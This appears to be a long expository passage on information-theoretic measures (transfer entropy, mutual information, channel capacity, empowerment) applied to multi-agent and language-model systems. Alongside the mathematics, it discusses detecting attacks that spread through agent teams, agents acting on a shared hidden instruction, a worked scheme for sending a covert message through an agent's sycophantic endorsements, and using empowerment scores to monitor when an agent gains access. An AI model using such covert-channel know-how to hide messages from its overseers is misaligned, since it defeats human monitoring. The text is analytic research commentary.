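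A 2026 revision of the paper applies this to the daily rises and falls of 252 stocks and the S&P 500 index. Intrinsic flow was significant from the index to 80 stocks, but not from any stock to the index. The paper concludes that the index drives those 80 stocks. But the index is a weighted average of stock prices. Traders may react to it, or news about the whole market may affect some prices a day late. The copies that read prompts at different times have the same pattern, with an intrinsic flow of 0.32 bits. Separating the kinds of flow corrects for synergy and shared history, but not for a common cause outside the data.

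### Prediction and cause

Defenders of transfer entropy do not claim that it measures causes. Lizier and Prokopenko say it measures predictive transfer, which is how much the source adds to an observer's prediction of the destination. They recommend Ay and Polani's *information flow* for measuring causal effects. It is a conditional mutual information for a system in which an experimenter sets the source and the destination's other inputs instead of observing them.

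Lizier and Prokopenko compared transfer entropy and information flow in a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates each cell based on its own state and its neighbors' states. Much of the row showed a repeating background pattern, where transfer entropy was almost zero because each cell's history predicted its future, but information flow was strong because changing a neighbor would have changed the cell. Only transfer entropy distinguished the background from *gliders*, patterns that travel across it. Average transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbor was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits conditional on the receiving cell's other neighbor. Average information flow between the same cells was 0.523 bits.

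Transfer entropy can miss the most dependable kind of influence, where one agent always responds to another on a regular schedule. If a manager agent hands a worker a task every fourth turn and the worker always does it, the worker's past predicts its behavior perfectly. Transfer entropy from the manager to the worker is then zero, even though the worker would stop if the manager did.

The two camps disagree mainly over terminology. James, Barnett and Crutchfield accept transfer entropy as a reduction in uncertainty and object only to calling it flow or transfer. Papadopoulos and Psannis more carefully call it "directed predictive dependence". *CASPIAN* (2026), a method for detecting attacks that spread through teams of language-model agents, calls its version of conditional transfer entropy "causal influence", but clearly defines this as "directed, history-conditioned predictive dependence".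 The name could still mislead readers who want to find out which agent an attack came from. If two agents read the same malicious document and one reacts a turn earlier, the measure could wrongly identify that agent as the source of the other's behavior unless the conditioning includes the document. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) likewise reports "directed influence asymmetries" based on a *semantic transfer entropy*, which uses language models to track meaning in conversations. Speakers also share a topic and background knowledge, and the effects of these could be mistaken for influence between them.

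### Shared information inside a group

In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) search for groups of agents by computing the MI between the hidden states, or internal activations, of every pair. They treat these values as link strengths in a network and split the network where its links are weakest. They warn that a high MI may come from interaction, common input, shared labels or a mixture of these, so interpreting it requires experimental controls.

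In the main experiment, twelve agents in three groups of four earned rewards for choosing the same action as their groupmates, with a bonus for matching a particular partner. The method separated the groups cleanly in four of five runs and found all of the pairs in every run. But each agent received two targets as input, one shared with its group and one shared with its partner. The agents were simple networks that had no memory and could not communicate or see each other. After training, each agent's hidden state depended only on its own input, so any true MI between groupmates must have come from the shared targets. The MI does not measure how the agents affected each other through their rewards during training.

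As a control, Berg and colleagues trained twelve agents separately, each to imitate one of three fixed networks. Agents that imitated the same network agreed 98.4% of the time without interacting. When each agent received its own random input during the measurement, links within the detected groups were only 1% stronger than links between them. When all agents received the same input, clear groups appeared. Berg and colleagues call these groups spurious and conclude that the method detects real coupling, not just similar behavior.

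This conclusion does not follow, because hidden states computed from independent inputs are independent regardless of the agents' history. Testing with separate inputs would therefore have revealed no groups in the main experiment either. A fairer control would give shared targets to agents that had trained alone.

Another set of experiments treats four names in a prompt as the agents and measures a small language model's hidden states at those names. In all five runs, the method recovered the teams that the prompt described. When the prompt's team labels contradicted its account of who worked with whom, the method grouped the names by label. These results tell us something about how the model represents a description, but the names are not agents and cannot form coalitions.

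The method may still be useful for finding agents whose internal states carry the same information. An overseer might want to know whether several agents are acting on the same hidden instruction, even if they never communicate.

### Changing what an agent does

An experimenter can test whether X influences Y by setting X's action with a coin flip and checking whether Y's next action changes. The table below compares this test with the observational measures. All values are in bits, and the last column is conditional on Y's past.

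| Case | MI at one time | Time-delayed MI | Transfer entropy | MI when a coin sets X's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies answer each new prompt together | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y answers each new prompt a turn after X | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Y repeats X's last random action | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y alternate by habit, in step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X alternates, Y does the opposite of X's last action | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

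The last two cases produce identical records of behavior, so we can't use any statistic computed from such a record to determine whether Y is following X or its own habit, however much data we have.

Jaques and colleagues trained agents with a reward for influence that relies on hypothetical interventions. For each action that agent k takes, the calculation compares agent j's resulting action probabilities with the average of j's probabilities over all actions k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take them. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

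D( p(j's action | k's action, situation) ‖ p(j's action | situation) )

The average of this reward over k's actions is the MI between the two agents' actions given the situation. Suppose j turns right 90% of the time when k waits and 10% of the time when k moves. If k waits half the time and moves half the time, it earns 0.53 bits for either action. If k moves only 1% of the time, it earns 2.4 bits for a move, but the average is 0.025 bits. Like CIC, the average therefore depends on how often k takes each action as well as on how j responds.

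One trained agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. When it moved, another agent that couldn't see the apple changed its plans. This was influence even though the apple caused the first agent to move, because the same movement without an apple would also have changed the other agent's plans.

The calculation requires j's action probabilities under actions that k didn't take. In the basic version, Jaques and colleagues read them directly from j's network, which requires access to that network and to everything else that affects j's choice, including its memory. Influencers also had to act first and could not be influenced themselves. A later version drops these requirements by having each agent learn a model that predicts the others' actions. This version avoids hidden common causes if the model accounts for everything k's choice depended on, because the rest of that choice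 is random. But the model can be inaccurate, especially for actions that k rarely takes, so agents earned the reward only for influencing agents they could see.

Influence also need not be helpful. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence another in a non-cooperative way. Blocking the other agent's path would be one example.

With language-model agents, researchers can often run an alternative scenario instead of predicting its outcome. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reset a team to the moment before a message, replace the message with another that the same agent might have written, and let the rest of the team finish. They do this mainly to calculate how much each message contributed to the final reward. The same runs also provide an estimate of influence, measured as the mutual information between the injected message and the team's response.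 Because the experimenters inject the message, it cannot share a hidden cause with the response.

Chen and colleagues estimated the mutual information (MI) between an injected first message and the final answer for a team of three agents on 150 math problems, using four alternative messages per problem and four runs for each message. The MI averaged 0.36 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four equally frequent messages. Sixteen runs per problem is a small sample, and although they applied the Miller–Madow correction, shuffling the message labels would help show how much of the 0.36 nats is sampling error. In 23 of the 75 problems with the highest estimated influence, all four messages led to the same average reward, so a message can affect the answer without affecting whether it is correct.

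Running the alternatives was also much more accurate than predicting them. With four runs per message, the method's ranking of messages by value correlated at 0.69 with a ranking from 16 fresh runs. A network trained to predict the values from earlier runs reached 0.29.

The method assumes that "the trace is the state", meaning the log contains everything that affects what happens next. The log must include tool results and memory, or the experimenter must resample them from the right distribution. If the original message led an agent to edit a database and the reset restores only the text, runs with alternative messages will still start from the edited database.

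Interventions can also show which features of a message influence its reader. Batra and colleagues removed parts of other agents' messages and measured the reader's preference, in log-odds, for their answer over its own earlier one. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answers alone shifted this preference by 0.59, and the reasoning without the final answer line shifted it by 1.31, though reasoning often reveals the answer. Labeling another agent's otherwise unchanged text as the reader's own shifted the preference toward that text by 0.75 to 1.30 across three models.

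They also tried to block the messages' effect by preventing the model's attention layers from reading them. This removed only 80% of the effect in Qwen3.5-9B, where 24 of the 32 layers pass information along in a way the block cannot stop. In the other two models, the block removed 117% and 132% as much of the effect as replacing the messages with neutral text did. Values above 100% suggest that the block disturbed something besides the messages' influence.

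## Channel capacity and the limits of an interface

A channel's capacity is the most information it could carry, which may be more than the mutual information measured in a given set of trials. Capacity matters because Shannon proved that, at any rate up to capacity, a sender can encode a message so that it arrives with as few errors as one likes. In his example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits per second and noise flips one in a hundred at random. The line's capacity is 919 bits per second, not 990, because the recipient doesn't know which digits are wrong. If the sender exceeds that rate, the recipient remains uncertain about the message by at least the excess. Getting close to capacity requires a code that covers long blocks of symbols, and the recipient has to wait for a whole block before decoding it.

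The sycophantic agent's capacity of 0.092 bits per trial has the same interpretation. Suppose someone wants to send a secret message by stating or withholding wrong opinions, and the recipient sees only whether the agent endorses the wrong answer. To send one bit, the sender could state a wrong opinion in all of 40 trials for "yes" and in none of them for "no". If the recipient reads ten or more wrong endorsements as a "yes", about 1% of the bits will be wrong, and reducing that error rate would take more trials per bit. According to the theorem, a better code needs only about 11 trials per bit for any target error rate, as long as the message is long enough.

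### When an agent behaves like a channel

A capacity computed from two behavior rates has this meaning only under certain conditions:

- The rates are the same in every trial, whatever happened in earlier trials.
- Chance affects each trial independently.
- The sender can choose any sequence of cues and use the agent many times.
- The recipient knows the rates and the code, and can wait for the end of a block.

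Memory can make the computed capacity too low or too high. Suppose an agent endorses the wrong answer exactly when the cue (whether the user states an opinion) has changed since the last trial. If the cues are random, the behavior rate is 50% with and without an opinion, so the computed capacity is zero. But a recipient who knows the rule and the first cue can work out all the others, so the agent transmits one bit per trial. Now suppose an agent decides in the first of 20 turns, with behavior rates of 40% and 10%, and then repeats itself. If users state their opinion in every turn or in none, the capacity computed from the pooled table is 0.092 bits per turn, but the agent transmits only 0.092 bits per conversation, or less than 0.005 per turn.

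Adaptation can make the capacity unreachable, because reaching it requires giving the agent frequent wrong opinions, which may make it suspicious. If the agent's rate with an opinion then fell from 40% to 20%, the channel would carry only about 0.014 bits per trial. A change of context, such as a provider's update to the model, may also cause a code that suits the old rates to fail.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) treats a language model as a channel with feedback and an internal state, and uses Massey's *directed information* instead of ordinary MI. Directed information sums, over turns, how much the inputs so far reduce uncertainty about the next output beyond what earlier outputs do. It is one bit per turn for the agent that reacts to changes, and zero after the first turn for the agent that repeats itself. Like transfer entropy, it depends on long histories, so estimating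 it takes far more data than estimating two behavior rates.

An experimenter can also start a fresh session for every trial, but the capacity then describes an agent without memory or adaptation, which users may never encounter. In most applications, nobody is encoding messages, so there is no reliable transmission at the capacity rate, though capacity is still a convenient summary of how distinguishable the two conditions are.

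### People as channels

Psychologists ran into these problems in the 1950s. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard one tone at a time and identified it by number. As the number of possible tones rose from 2 to 14, the input rose from 1 to 3.8 bits, but the mutual information between tones and answers leveled off at about 2.5 bits. Miller called this plateau the listener's channel capacity. Capacity was 2.3 bits for judgments of loudness and 1.9 bits for saltiness. The average across all the simple judgments he reviewed was 2.6 bits, enough to distinguish six or seven categories.

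The plateau hardly changed when the range of pitches varied by a factor of about 20, which was good evidence that it reflected a limit in the listener. Miller found that the same limit didn't explain short-term memory. People can recall about seven decimal digits, or 23 bits. If bits were the limit, they should recall only two or three random words of 10 bits each, but they recall about five. Miller concluded that memory holds a certain number of familiar units, or *chunks*, almost regardless of how many bits each contains.

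Even for tones, the plateau does not quite match the theorem. A capacity of 2.5 bits corresponds to identifying six tones without error, but listeners made frequent mistakes with five. Transmitting 2.5 bits per tone without error would require a code that spreads each message over many tones, which listeners could not use because they had to answer after each one.

*Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, a critique of this research, lists further assumptions of communication theory, including that all errors are equally important. It also includes a table of 1,720 judgments of ten sound levels spaced 2 decibels apart. The MI in this table is 1.65 bits, and the answers were exactly right in 52% of cases and within one level in 93%. Shuffling the names of the answers would make most of them wrong, many by a wide margin, without changing the MI.

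In 2003, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce argued that information theory had faded from psychology mainly because it treats alternatives as interchangeable, whereas real stimuli resemble each other to different degrees. When people identify tones, their answers also depend on the preceding tone and answer, so successive trials aren't independent. *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, a workshop summary, cites Luce for another difficulty, connecting uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes are. This difficulty also applies to agents, because mutual information treats confusing "archive" with "move" the same as confusing "archive" with "delete".

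### Size, capacity and transfer

When one agent sends messages to another, "capacity" can refer to three quantities. *Interface size* is the logarithm of the number of different messages the format allows. For text, this is the number of tokens times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vector, it is the number of dimensions times the number of bits per dimension. *Shannon capacity* also accounts for noise and which messages the recipient can tell apart. *Transferred information* is the mutual information between what a particular sender has to report and what a particular recipient does, given the code they actually use.

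Suppose a message has four binary digits, so the interface size is 4 bits. If the recipient reads only the first two digits, the capacity is 2 bits. If the sender reports only whether a test passed, and the test passes half the time, the sender transfers at most 1 bit. It transfers nothing if the messages for "passed" and "failed" differ only in the last two digits, because the recipient does not read them. As long as the message is the only link between the agents, transferred information cannot exceed capacity, and capacity cannot exceed interface size.

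### Tokens against hidden states

This distinction matters for *latent communication*, in which language-model agents exchange internal activations instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of such methods, calculates that a token can reveal at most 15 to 17 bits about the hidden state that produced it. The survey contrasts this with the hidden state's "raw" capacity of more than 40,000 bits, and presents the gap as the reason latent communication has higher information density.

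The bound for tokens is sound, because a token's entropy is at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size. But the 40,000 bits are the size of the interface, and the hidden state may contain far less information. A language model computes its hidden state from the preceding text, so the state's entropy can't exceed the text's. For a text of 100 tokens, that limit is at most about 1,700 bits. A recipient that runs the same model and has the same text could compute the state itself, so receiving it might save time but would provide no new information.

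Comparing one hidden state with one token is also misleading, because agents can send more than one token. About 2,500 tokens have an interface size of 40,000 bits, though real text carries less because much of it is predictable. Liu recognizes most of this elsewhere in the survey, noting that a message can have many tokens, that a richer representation isn't necessarily more useful, and that a theory of the field must distinguish capacity from usable task information.

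In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that 64 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carry at most 1,101 bits. They give no number for continuous hidden states, because the effective capacity depends on numerical precision and on whether the receiver can interpret the states. With 4,096 dimensions of 16 bits each, 64 hidden states would have an interface size of about 4.2 million bits.

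Their method takes the hidden states behind the last 64 tokens of a message, rotates and rescales them to resemble the receiver's normal input, and places them before its prompt. Their experiments with the model Qwen3-4B show how little interface size predicts. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

| What the receiver gets | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| 16 aligned states | 81.1 |
| 32 aligned states | 81.5 |
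| 64 aligned states | 82.4 |
| 128 aligned states | 80.6 |
| 64 states aligned by ridge regression | 74.9 |
| 64 vectors of random noise | 48.8 |

An eightfold difference in message size changed the average score by less than two points, and the largest message scored lowest. At a constant size of 64 vectors, the average ranged from 48.8% to 82.4%. Agents that communicated in text scored 78.9%, so the aligned states had an advantage of only 3.5 points over text, although their interface is thousands of times larger than that of 64 tokens. With another model, OLMo3-7B-Think, a method that passes on the sender's stored attention data from every layer scored 55.1%, compared with 73.9% for text.

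None of these scores measures the transferred information directly. In a case study by Peng and colleagues, the receiver had to restate a medical plan from the aligned states alone. Given only 16 states, it mentioned *koilonychia*, the medical term for the patient's flat nails, which was missing from the corresponding 16 tokens. They take this as evidence that the states carried more information than the tokens. But those tokens named the diagnosis, Plummer-Vinson syndrome, and koilonychia is one of its well-known signs, so the receiver could have inferred it. A fair control would give the receiver the same 16 tokens as text.

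*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a significant but modest effect of transferred activations for one pair of models, and leaves the channel's capacity, code and error rate as an open problem. Its data set has only 180 trials, so by the theorem of McAllester and Stratos, a lower bound that holds for every distribution could not exceed about 22 bits. Experimenters can avoid this limit by choosing the distribution themselves. If the sender receives a random 20-digit number and the receiver nearly always reproduces it, the channel must have carried close to 66 bits.

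### A code that the agents have to invent

Even a noiseless channel of known size is of little use without a shared code. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman, et al., 2026), two copies of the language model GPT-5.4 mini played 200 rounds of a signaling game with eight objects, such as a small red circle. In each round, both agents saw four of the objects, and the sender had to indicate one using a short string of letters with no agreed meaning. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some agents saw only the 20 most recent rounds, while others could also keep a private notebook.

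Talebirad and colleagues varied the number of possible strings from 4 to 125 and call this number the channel's capacity. In bits, capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that number, which equals the interface size because the channel was noiseless. Giving each of the eight objects its own string takes 3 bits. The table shows the average accuracy in the last 50 rounds and a rough estimate of how much information about the target reached the receiver's choice. The estimate assumes that wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other three candidates, and it cannot exceed 2 bits because there were only four candidates.

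| Possible strings | Interface size (bits) | Accuracy with notebook | Transferred (bits) | Accuracy without notebook | Transferred (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.0 | 54.2% | 0.28 | 54.2% | 0.28 |
| 25 | 4.6 | 86.7% | 1.22 | 74.7% | 0.78 |
| 64 | 6.0 | 76.0% | 0.82 | 58.0% | 0.35 |

With eight strings, a perfect code existed, but the agents rarely found it. If the sender used the same string for two objects early on, only one unused string could fix the problem, and the agents seldom agreed on it. Extra strings made this problem easier to fix, but with 64 strings, agents without a notebook saw each string too rarely to learn its meaning. Doubling their window from 20 to 40 rounds didn't help, though this was tested only in single runs. With notebooks, some senders kept reassigning strings that the receiver had already learned.

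The results for 25 and 64 strings come from only three runs each, and the drop at 64 without a notebook could be due to chance. The difference between 8 and 25 strings with a notebook was significant (p = 0.024).

The agents could play this game perfectly with 2 bits rather than 3. Both see the same four candidates, so they could order them alphabetically and use one of four strings to send the target's position. A cruder code that assigns each of the four strings to a fixed pair of objects would still be right 79% of the time, because the other object in the target's pair is often not among the candidates. In single runs with four strings, the agents reached only 54% accuracy with a notebook and 48% without one.

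Talebirad and colleagues traced most of the loss to the senders. Most senders used six or fewer different strings for the eight objects, and the receivers interpreted those strings nearly as well as any fixed decoder could have.

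## Empowerment as a measure of power or capability

*Empowerment* is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later perceptions of its environment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in two 2005 papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as a drive that an animal or robot could follow when it has no specific task. They argued that money, social status and mobility in board games are all valuable because they give their owner more options. Researchers now also use empowerment to estimate how capable AI agents are and how much power people keep when they rely on AI systems.

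### Counting the states an agent can reach

For an agent that takes n actions in a row, empowerment is

E = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

where S is what the agent's sensors register after the last action. The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do, which may differ greatly from what it does.

In a noiseless world, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome. H(S|A) is then zero, and MI equals the entropy of S, which is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on an infinite grid can stay put or step to any of the four neighboring cells. With one action it can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. Two actions allow 25 sequences but lead to only 13 different cells, or 3.70 bits. Five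 actions lead to 61 cells, or 5.93 bits.

Empowerment depends on which states count as different. Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on the grid that the agent could push. When the agent perceived the box, its five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because it could end in the same cell with the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not perceive it, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could change the world just as much. For software agents, the researcher usually chooses which states to distinguish. An agent that can save a document under any of a million file names has about 20 bits of empowerment if the names are part of the state, and perhaps none if they aren't.

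Empowerment also depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which it is computed. In a maze of 100 cells, one-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and depended only on the walls next to the agent, while ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was highest in central places. With a long enough horizon, the agent could reach every cell from every other, so empowerment would be 6.64 bits everywhere and could not distinguish a good position from a bad one. *Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) calls this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Empowerment is also the same everywhere if the sensors record every past action, because each action sequence then leads to its own state.

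In the original, *open-loop* definition, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In the *closed-loop* form, later actions can depend on what the agent observes along the way. Suppose a web page has one button that archives a file and one that deletes it, and puts them in random order before showing their labels. If the agent has to choose between left and right in advance, it cannot influence what happens to the file, so its open-loop empowerment over the file is zero. An agent that reads the labels first can bring about either outcome, so its closed-loop empowerment is one bit. The closed-loop form suits language-model agents better because they read a new page or tool result before nearly every action, although Salge and colleagues expected the two forms to differ little in most scenarios.

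### Estimating it for language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose empowerment as a measure of general capability that doesn't require anyone to write tasks and score them. What they estimate is *effective empowerment*,

I(A; S* | S)

where S is the current state, A the agent's next action and S* a randomly chosen later state, with nearer ones more likely. This is an average conditional MI under the agent's own behavior. It leaves out the maximization that defines capacity, so it measures something about what the agent does and not what it could do.

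Their estimator, EELMA, turns observations and actions into numerical vectors and trains two critics with InfoNCE. One critic scores how well the current observation predicts a later one, and the other scores how well the current observation and action together predict it. The estimate is the average difference between their scores. Each critic is trained on a lower bound on MI, but the difference between their scores is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bias can remain, and some of their estimates are negative.

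They first checked EELMA on two text-based games where they could compute the true value by counting. In Gridworld, the agent walks around a small grid and can push boxes, and in the Tower of Hanoi it moves disks between three rods. Across states, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values. They then had a small language model paraphrase the observations, so that many different sentences described the same state. Counting failed because it treated every sentence as a new state, while EELMA's typical error stayed at 0.048 bits in Gridworld and 0.127 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi error is hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, where the average estimate for the paraphrased game is 0.025 bits and the true average is 0.295. Those averages differ by 0.27 bits, so the typical error should be at least that large, unless the two results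 come from different runs or weight the states differently.

Effective empowerment closely tracked reward in the games. Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and reward fell as well. Letting agents remember more of their previous steps raised both. Adding boxes or disks lowered reward and the share of the maximum possible empowerment that agents achieved.

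The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on copies of real kinds of websites. Song and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on four sites, and report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward on three of them. Reward here is discounted, so a success counts for less the more steps it took. These are the results of three of the models on the copy of Reddit:

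| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest effective empowerment. Even when performance is measured by discounted reward, o3 beat GPT-4o-mini on this site and on GitLab but had lower empowerment on both. With four models, this reversal limits the rank correlation to at most 0.8, so the reported values may be linear correlations. Those would depend heavily on GPT-4o, which had the highest reward and empowerment on all three sites. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the rank correlation was 0.39, which would arise by chance more than 10% of the time even if the combinations were independent. Simpler measures had lower correlations, such as the entropy of the pages visited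 (0.16) or of the actions (0.09).

On the fourth site, a shop, reward and empowerment were unrelated. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right pages. Qwen2.5-32B had fairly high empowerment on Reddit but did badly, which they attribute to the model leaving the test site in 41% of its runs for external ones such as the real Reddit. This made its later states more varied.

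A second benchmark, τ-bench, has agents handle customer service with software tools. On airline tasks, three sizes of Qwen2.5 ranked in the same order by empowerment as by reward, which would happen by chance one time in six. On retail tasks, where they succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the two rankings were opposite. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls and got many different error messages back, so their actions shared a lot of information with what followed.

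### An agent that always takes the best action

Conditional mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about the agent's action in a given state. If an agent always takes the one best action in each state, that uncertainty is zero, so the agent's effective empowerment is also zero, however much it achieves. Song and colleagues avoid this in practice by giving the agents many different goals and not showing the goals to the estimator. Two runs can then pass through the same state and continue differently.

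The consequences are easy to see for an agent on the open grid that takes a single step and should end up in a particular cell:

| Goals and behavior | Goals reached | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment given the goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same goal, always reached | 100% | 2.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equally likely goals, always reached | 100% | 2.32 | 1 | 0 |
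| Five equally likely goals, always reached | 100% | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Five equally likely goals, each with its own wrong cell | 0% | 2.32 | 2.32 | 0 |
| Five equally likely goals, random steps | 20% | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

For the three agents that always succeed, effective empowerment reflects only the variety of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves more generally that if someone pursues a hidden goal without any randomness, all of the directed information from their actions to the course of events is information about the goal. So although the formula for effective empowerment doesn't include goals, its value depends on which goals the experimenter assigns. Agents can be compared fairly only if they all receive the same goals, as they did on each of the WebArena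 sites.

The hidden goal is also a common cause of the agent's earlier and later actions. Suppose an agent is assigned to buy either shoes or a hat, with equal probability, and always succeeds. If it first moves the mouse over an empty part of the page, left for shoes and right for a hat, the movement shares one bit of information with the later purchase but has no effect on it. Salge and colleagues require the researcher to rule out common causes, but EELMA only observes actions, so it cannot distinguish actions that influence what happens later from actions that merely reveal what the agent is about to do.

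The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect a link between empowerment and reward, adapted from work by Myers and colleagues. The square root of empowerment is at most β/e times the agent's expected return (e ≈ 2.718). This assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with expected reward, at a rate set by β. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always taking the best action, and the return that a given empowerment guarantees shrinks toward zero. The return in the bound also includes a bonus for randomness, so it isn't the task reward that the experiments measured.

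The experiments support a narrower use of effective empowerment, as a way to detect certain failures. Given the same varied goals, an agent that gets stuck in loops or attempts impossible moves, as agents often did in the games, will have low effective empowerment. A high value is harder to interpret because success, aimless variety and leaving the test site can all produce it.

Empowerment comes closest to the ordinary meaning of power in an experiment with passwords. Song and colleagues changed one WebArena site so that agents had to find the login details on a hidden page and enter them before they could use the administrator's panel. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details averaged 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones, and most of the reliable difference came from the passwords. The estimator was given no information about the importance of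 logging in, so a monitor could use such scores to find moments when an agent gains access to something.

### Whether empowerment is power

The idea that power consists of open options predates the empowerment formula. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) trace it to the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who wanted to act in ways that increase the number of choices. They also cite research on learned helplessness, which people can develop when their actions seem to have no effect, and a study in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment.

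*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) compares several measures of power in a model of a person who increasingly follows an AI advisor. A suitable measure should not assume a probability distribution over goals, and it should track the ability to steer events rather than good luck. It should be zero for an advisor whose messages have no effect, and it should make it possible to calculate how much power a person has lost.

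Empowerment meets the first two requirements, but POWER, a measure by Turner and colleagues, meets neither because it averages the best achievable reward over an assumed distribution of goals. An agent that receives large rewards whatever it does has high POWER but no empowerment. Like mutual information, empowerment cannot increase through further processing of the signal.

Oberman rejects empowerment because it fails the last requirement. It has no connection to anything the person values, so a loss of two bits doesn't measure how much of what they value they can still attain. In his simplest example, a person chooses in every round between a hard task they value and an easy one they don't. If they follow an advisor instead of their own choice half the time, the capacity from their own choice to what they end up doing is 0.32 bits, whether the advisor always recommends the valued task or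 always the easy one. In the first case, they do the valued task every time, and in the second only half the time. Oberman's loss index, which requires knowing what the person values, is zero in the first case and half a task per round in the second.

The drop in empowerment in the first case still reflects a real loss, because the person couldn't reliably do the easy task if they changed their mind. Oberman also calculates what the person can guarantee regardless of what the advisor recommends, and this falls by half in both cases.

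Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment to a measure that does refer to goals. *Individual power*, which Heitzig and Potham proposed, starts from the probability C(g) that a person would attain goal g if they pursued it, and combines these over a list of candidate goals:

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ determines how much a few reliable options count relative to many uncertain ones. If the person can attain all N goals with certainty, the result is log₂ N. The paper links this to empowerment through *goal revelation*, the MI between the person's goal and the course of events, and proves that

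B ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to events ≤ empowerment

B is a lower limit that rises with individual power. If ζ is 1, attaining a goal later counts as much as attaining it sooner, and c is the average chance of attaining the goals, then

B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

when c is at least 1/N, and zero otherwise. Here h(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c. The result holds under these conditions:

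- The world has finitely many states, everyone can observe them fully, and the interaction lasts a fixed number of steps.
- The AI system's choices depend only on the current state and not on the person's goal, which it doesn't know.
- The person keeps one goal throughout, and all candidate goals are equally likely.
- No course of events satisfies two of the goals, and none of them is already satisfied at the start.

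Only B needs the equal probabilities and the last condition. Empowerment is the closed-loop form, and it counts whole sequences of events, not just final states.

Low empowerment therefore limits how reliably a person can attain a range of such goals. A person who can always attain any of four such goals must have at least 2 bits of empowerment. If they have only 1 bit, their average chance of attaining the four goals cannot exceed about 81%.

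High empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent can attain its goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot that can enable one of two interfaces. The first has seven switches that don't matter for any goal. In each step, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 courses of events, or 9 bits. The second lets the person attain one of the four goals in any one of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would therefore give them the useless switches, and adding more switches widens the gap without limit. Salge and colleagues had already noted that an agent that maximizes its own empowerment won't seek out a goal state with few options.

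Goal revelation can mislead too. Suppose an interface archives when a person asks it to delete, and deletes when they ask it to archive. Events reveal the person's goal as well as they did before the swap, but the person never gets what they want. Empowerment doesn't change either. But a person who notices the swap can ask for the opposite. Their individual power is zero only as long as they act as if the interface worked normally, so empowerment may better describe what they could do after learning how it works.

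To see how far the measures agree in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each, in which random probabilities linked eight actions to five outcomes. Every outcome was also a goal, so there were no useless options. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation, and B was 0.274 bits. Empowerment and B ranked the states similarly, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.58. In 57.8% of environments, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. Chance agreement would be only 2% with 50 states, although the paper compares the result to a coin flip. Empowerment may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for power when most of the outcomes it counts matter to someone.

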